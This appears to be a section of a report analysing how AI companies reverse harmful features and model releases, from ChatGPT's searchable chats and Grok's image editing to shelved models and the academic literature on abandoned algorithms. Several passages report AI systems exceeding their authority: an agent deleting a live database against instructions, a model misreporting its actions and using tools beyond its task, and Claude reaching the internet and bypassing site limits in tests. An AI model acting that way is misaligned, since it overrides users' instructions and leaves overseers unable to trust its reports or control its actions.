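ChatGPT lets users share a conversation by creating a link to it. In 2025 OpenAI added a box that users could tick to let search engines find the shared conversation. On 30 July the magazine *Fast Company* reported that a Google search turned up thousands of these chats, some about mental health or other private matters. OpenAI removed the option the next day. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that had made it too easy for people to share things by accident.

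Users had ticked the box themselves, and nobody had hacked anything. The feature worked as designed, so a company looking for technical faults would have found none. OpenAI asked search engines to drop the links, but the news site 404 Media later reported that a researcher had already collected almost 100,000 conversations. Removing the box prevented new leaks but didn't help people whose chats were in that collection.

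A feature of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did far more damage. In late December 2025 the social network X, which belongs to xAI, added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok, without asking the person who had posted it. People used it to undress women and children in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, later estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

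On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation and editing on its site to paying subscribers. The British government called this insulting, because it turned an abusive function into a paid one. Grok's separate app and website remained open to people who didn't pay. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

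The order of these two steps mattered a great deal at an estimated rate of more than 270,000 sexualised images a day. X could have switched off the button on the first day and worked out a narrower rule afterwards. The second restriction was also incomplete. Reuters reported in February that its journalists had tried Grok again and obtained sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. Without such tests, a company may announce a withdrawal that has largely not taken effect.

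### Two reversals in July 2026

Meta launched the tool with its image model, Muse Image. Users could name a public Instagram account and have Meta's chatbot make pictures based on that account's photos. According to Lacsina's *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*, Meta pointed to its existing privacy controls, but people asked whether they had ever knowingly agreed and whether strangers could now use their faces. Meta told TechCrunch that it had paused the tool to refine it, but did not say whether the tool would return.

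Sources differ on how long the tool lasted. Lacsina gives less than a week, Campaign India's *Meta removes controversial AI feature within days of launch* gives four days, and Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, gives a week. Four days is probably right, since it also fits Lacsina's account and Stan's figure seems rounded.

Google withdrew a feature even faster. On 30 July it added a "create image" button to Google Earth, which let users generate pictures on top of real satellite imagery. Journalists and researchers, who use Google Earth to check whether a bombing or a flood took place, were furious. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) describes tests in which the news agency AFP got the tool to fabricate an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia.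 Google first replied that every picture carried an invisible watermark and that its policies banned misinformation. It removed the button on 31 July, which was less than a day after release according to Bonifacic's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026).

Google's stated reason was that, although it had seen professionals put the feature to good use, it had also seen screenshots that appeared to break its policies. It said it would work on "stronger guardrails" but didn't specify how strong they would have to be. Google's policy set rules for users, but no number of violations at which Google itself had to act. AFP's tests suggest that the company could have found the problem before launch by asking the tool for a few alarming pictures.

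### Memory, tools and autonomy

Few of the 16 cases involve the kinds of features the invented browser assistant combines. ChatGPT's browsing feature used tools, but only to read. Microsoft's history search in Edge and Google's Ask Photos, which answers questions about a user's picture library, both searched personal records. Google had offered Ask Photos to a small group since September 2024. When a user complained in June 2025, a product manager replied that the rollout was on hold because speed, quality and ease of use were not good enough. Google resumed the rollout about three weeks later.

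Grok's replies on X come closest to autonomy, because the chatbot posts publicly without anyone approving each message. In July 2025, an update made it echo extremist posts, and it praised Hitler. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours. The company deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying, and removed the code and instructions responsible.

The series contains no case in which a company withdrew a general-purpose agent because it had done something harmful while working for a customer. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted an investor's live database after he had told the agent not to touch it. Replit's chief executive called this unacceptable, and the company separated test data from live data but kept the agent on sale. Anthropic likewise responded to attacks on its browser extension with patches and better safeguards while it widened access.

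Repairing a feature can be better than withdrawing it. If the separation works, Replit's customers are better off with the agent than without it. But harm by an agent usually affects one customer at a time, in a private account, so it rarely produces an image that thousands of people share. Agents are also central to what these companies sell. Both facts would make a withdrawal less likely, and neither depends on how serious the harm is.

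Meta's AI app is a closer comparison to ChatGPT's searchable chats. In June 2025, journalists found medical and legal questions in the app's public Discover feed from people who seemed not to realise they had published them. Meta added a warning before users posted and kept the feed. OpenAI faced nearly the same problem seven weeks later, and within a day it removed the option to make chats searchable. That option was only a tick box that hardly anyone would miss, whereas the feed was a main attraction of Meta's new app.

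Google also kept its AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, after one of them recommended putting glue on pizza in May 2024. It restricted which kinds of questions produced them, drew less on jokes and forum posts, and later expanded the feature to many more countries.

### Models that companies held back

A decision not to release a model is weak evidence of what the same company would do with a product already in use.

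OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it truthfully reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking.

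These faults concern autonomy, and OpenAI found them by measurement before users could complain. The company deserves credit for acting on the result, since a better model was due within weeks and its competitors were not waiting. But it had a good fallback in GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month.

Outsiders could not tell how far the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standards next time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision, noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined the standards, and asked for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to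 cause harm.

OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra itself in August because of the model's cyberattack capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI then planned to release the model with its most advanced cyber functions open only to a group of testers at first. A restricted release followed the delay, and the public got the model in September.

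Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models. The aim, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident had prompted the delay. It came 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when bad news for sales would be especially unwelcome.

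The pause doesn't belong in the table because it leaves every existing model on sale. It is meant to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, but there is no published test for deciding when they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that halting AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, and adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That promise depends on a change of mind that outsiders cannot observe.

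A company can also limit its own use of its models without changing customers' access, as Anthropic did in 2026. On 23 July it began to review the records of its cybersecurity tests, found that Claude might have reached the open internet during some of them, and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the company noticed the problem. Anthropic also paused some training and moved staff to security work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet "security exit criteria" before returning to its old work. In October the company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, as Southern (2026) describes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits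 During Internal Tests*.

### Abandoned systems elsewhere

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) analysed 40 cases, including some from government, in which an organisation stopped designing, developing or using an algorithm because of harm that it did or might do. It found a common sequence of six phases: somebody discovers a harm, diagnoses its cause and spreads the news, critics and the organisation argue about it, the organisation decides what to do, and the system comes out of use. The phases can repeat. Apple, for example, answered the BBC by promising better labels, and reached a decision only after further false headlines.

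The study also found that whether an algorithm is abandoned depends on its technical and social context. The AI cases fit this finding. For example, Google Earth worked well without its new button, and the people who objected to the button were professional investigators with large audiences.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, mostly in Europe, North America and Australia. Protest, critical journalism and lawsuits were common causes, and many cases had more than one cause. In about half of the 61 cases, one reason was that the agency itself doubted the system worked. Public agencies have to justify their spending to auditors, so a fraud detector that finds no fraud is embarrassing. A company can keep a consumer feature that achieves little for years, because leaving it in place costs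 little.

Governments are no quicker to withdraw things, though. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, and many of the debts were false. The scheme was a national scandal by early 2017, but the government did not stop using the method until November 2019, during a legal challenge. Admitting the fault meant repaying hundreds of millions of dollars.

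Both studies began with systems that somebody had already abandoned, so neither can show how often harmful systems survive.

### Testing four claims

The first claim is that reversals follow public complaint more often than internal measurement. In 12 of the 16 cases, the pressure clearly came from outside the company, from users, journalists, lawyers or regulators. Three cases were mixed: the limits on Bing Chat, the GPT-4o rollback and the pause of Ask Photos. Microsoft limited Bing Chat conversations to five questions each after reports of threatening and lovesick replies, but justified the number with its own data on how many questions people usually needed. In the remaining case, ChatGPT's browsing, OpenAI said only that it had learned of the problem.

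The pattern is strong, but it partly reflects how the cases came to light. A company that removes a feature because of its own figures has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to notice. Companies can act on their own measurements, as when internal tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That case does little to contradict the pattern, because a model that nobody outside the company has used can't attract complaints. The record has no clear case of a company withdrawing a feature because of its own measurements once customers had it.

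Lacsina sees a wider shift towards releasing AI products quickly and refining them based on the public's reaction. If so, companies are relying on public reports to find problems, which works for a fake satellite image but poorly for a leaked address.

The second claim is that reversals are fast when they are easy to carry out. Of the 14 cases with at least a rough figure for timing, half happened within three weeks of release. But time since release is a poor measure of speed because it includes the time before anyone objected. Meta's AI profiles were on Instagram for more than a year, largely forgotten, until users found them around New Year 2025 and Meta deleted them within days. The next table therefore gives the time from the first prominent complaint.

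| Feature | Time from complaint to reversal | What the company gave up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Earth's "create image" | About 1 day | A new button |
| ChatGPT's searchable chats | 1 day | A tick box |
| Gemini's images of people | About 2 days | Part of a new feature |
| ChatGPT's "Sky" voice | About a week | One voice of five |
| Grok's image editing | About 2 weeks | Some uses of a popular feature |
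| Apple's news summaries | 45 days | Part of a feature it had advertised heavily |
| Character.AI's chats for under-18s | About 13 months | The main product, for a group of its users |

Character.AI is an app for conversations with invented characters. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of the characters, killed himself. The company added safety measures and fought the case. A year later it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and it phased these chats out by 25 November 2025. The company had said that minors were less than 10% of its users, but even that modest share was enough to slow the decision.

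The order in the table fits the claim well, though not perfectly. Apple's delay was partly technical. Replika removed something that many subscribers were paying for within weeks of an order from Italy's data protection authority, so a regulator can make a company reverse quickly even when doing so is expensive. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because outsiders don't know what each reversal cost and may assume it was cheap because it was quick.

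The result is still useful to a company planning a trial, because it suggests that follow-through can vary within the same company. OpenAI removed a tick box within a day, but it might take much longer to withdraw an agent on which its revenue depends. Keeping a feature easy to withdraw, with a separate flag and a tested fallback, probably makes follow-through more likely than a sincere intention to withdraw it does.

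The evidence is weaker for the claim that most reversals are temporary. Six features came back in whole or in part, six have not, and four cases are open or unclear. The time before a feature returned ranged from four days, for the first loosening of Bing Chat's limits, to about eight months, for Apple's summaries.

Most of the features that returned had a fault that engineers could repair, such as Gemini's historical pictures or ChatGPT's habit of reproducing whole web pages. Where a feature remained withdrawn, people had often objected to the feature itself. The actor Scarlett Johansson complained that the "Sky" voice sounded like hers after she had declined to provide one. OpenAI said the voice was somebody else's, but fixing an error would not have made it acceptable to her. Meta's Instagram tool looks like the second kind. Google Earth's button might be either, since a stronger filter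 could block fake bomb craters but would not satisfy people who want no invented images in Google Earth.

The last claim is that few reversals follow a criterion written beforehand. No company in the 16 cases pointed to a published rule for when to withdraw the feature. The cases are not a random sample of all reversals. If they were, none out of 16 would rule out the possibility that more than about 17% of all reversals follow such a rule, because 0.83^16 is roughly 5%. Some companies may have had a private rule, but a company under attack for a bad feature would have had a strong reason to mention it.

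This doesn't show whether written criteria work, since they can't prompt many reversals if hardly any features have them. The cases do show that companies without such criteria improvise under pressure. X first tried charging for access, Apple tried adding a label, and Google pointed to watermarks, but each then had to take a stronger step.

### Quiet reversals and unknown releases

The most serious gap is the reversals that never became public. Perini and colleagues tested their method on about 2,000 past experiments at Meta, and a company that runs experiments on that scale must routinely drop changes that do badly. Most affected users would never know they had seen something different. These quiet reversals probably outnumber the public ones many times over. They would also be more likely to be prompted by internal measurement, and perhaps by a written threshold, so including them could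 overturn the first and last results. But those experiments measure how well a product performs, so a harmful feature can do very well in them.

The number of releases that deserved withdrawal is also unknown. The follow-through rate is the number of features that companies withdrew divided by the number that deserved it. With 16 reversals in these four years, the rate would be 80% if only 20 features had deserved withdrawal, and about 3% if 500 had. For the rate to reach 41%, where the worked example broke even, no more than 39 could have deserved it. The industry has released thousands of AI features since 2023, so it would be surprising if the number were that low. But without a written criterion, there is no agreed way to decide which features deserved withdrawal, and counting any quiet withdrawals would raise the rate.

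The dates also make reversals look faster than they are. A feature released in November 2026 has had only weeks to fail, so slow reversals of recent features are missing. News outlets are also more likely to cover a feature that lasts one day than one that a company gradually restricts over two years.

A company could measure how often it follows through by listing every trial, its criterion, whether the feature met that criterion, and what happened next. None of the companies in the table appears to publish such a list.
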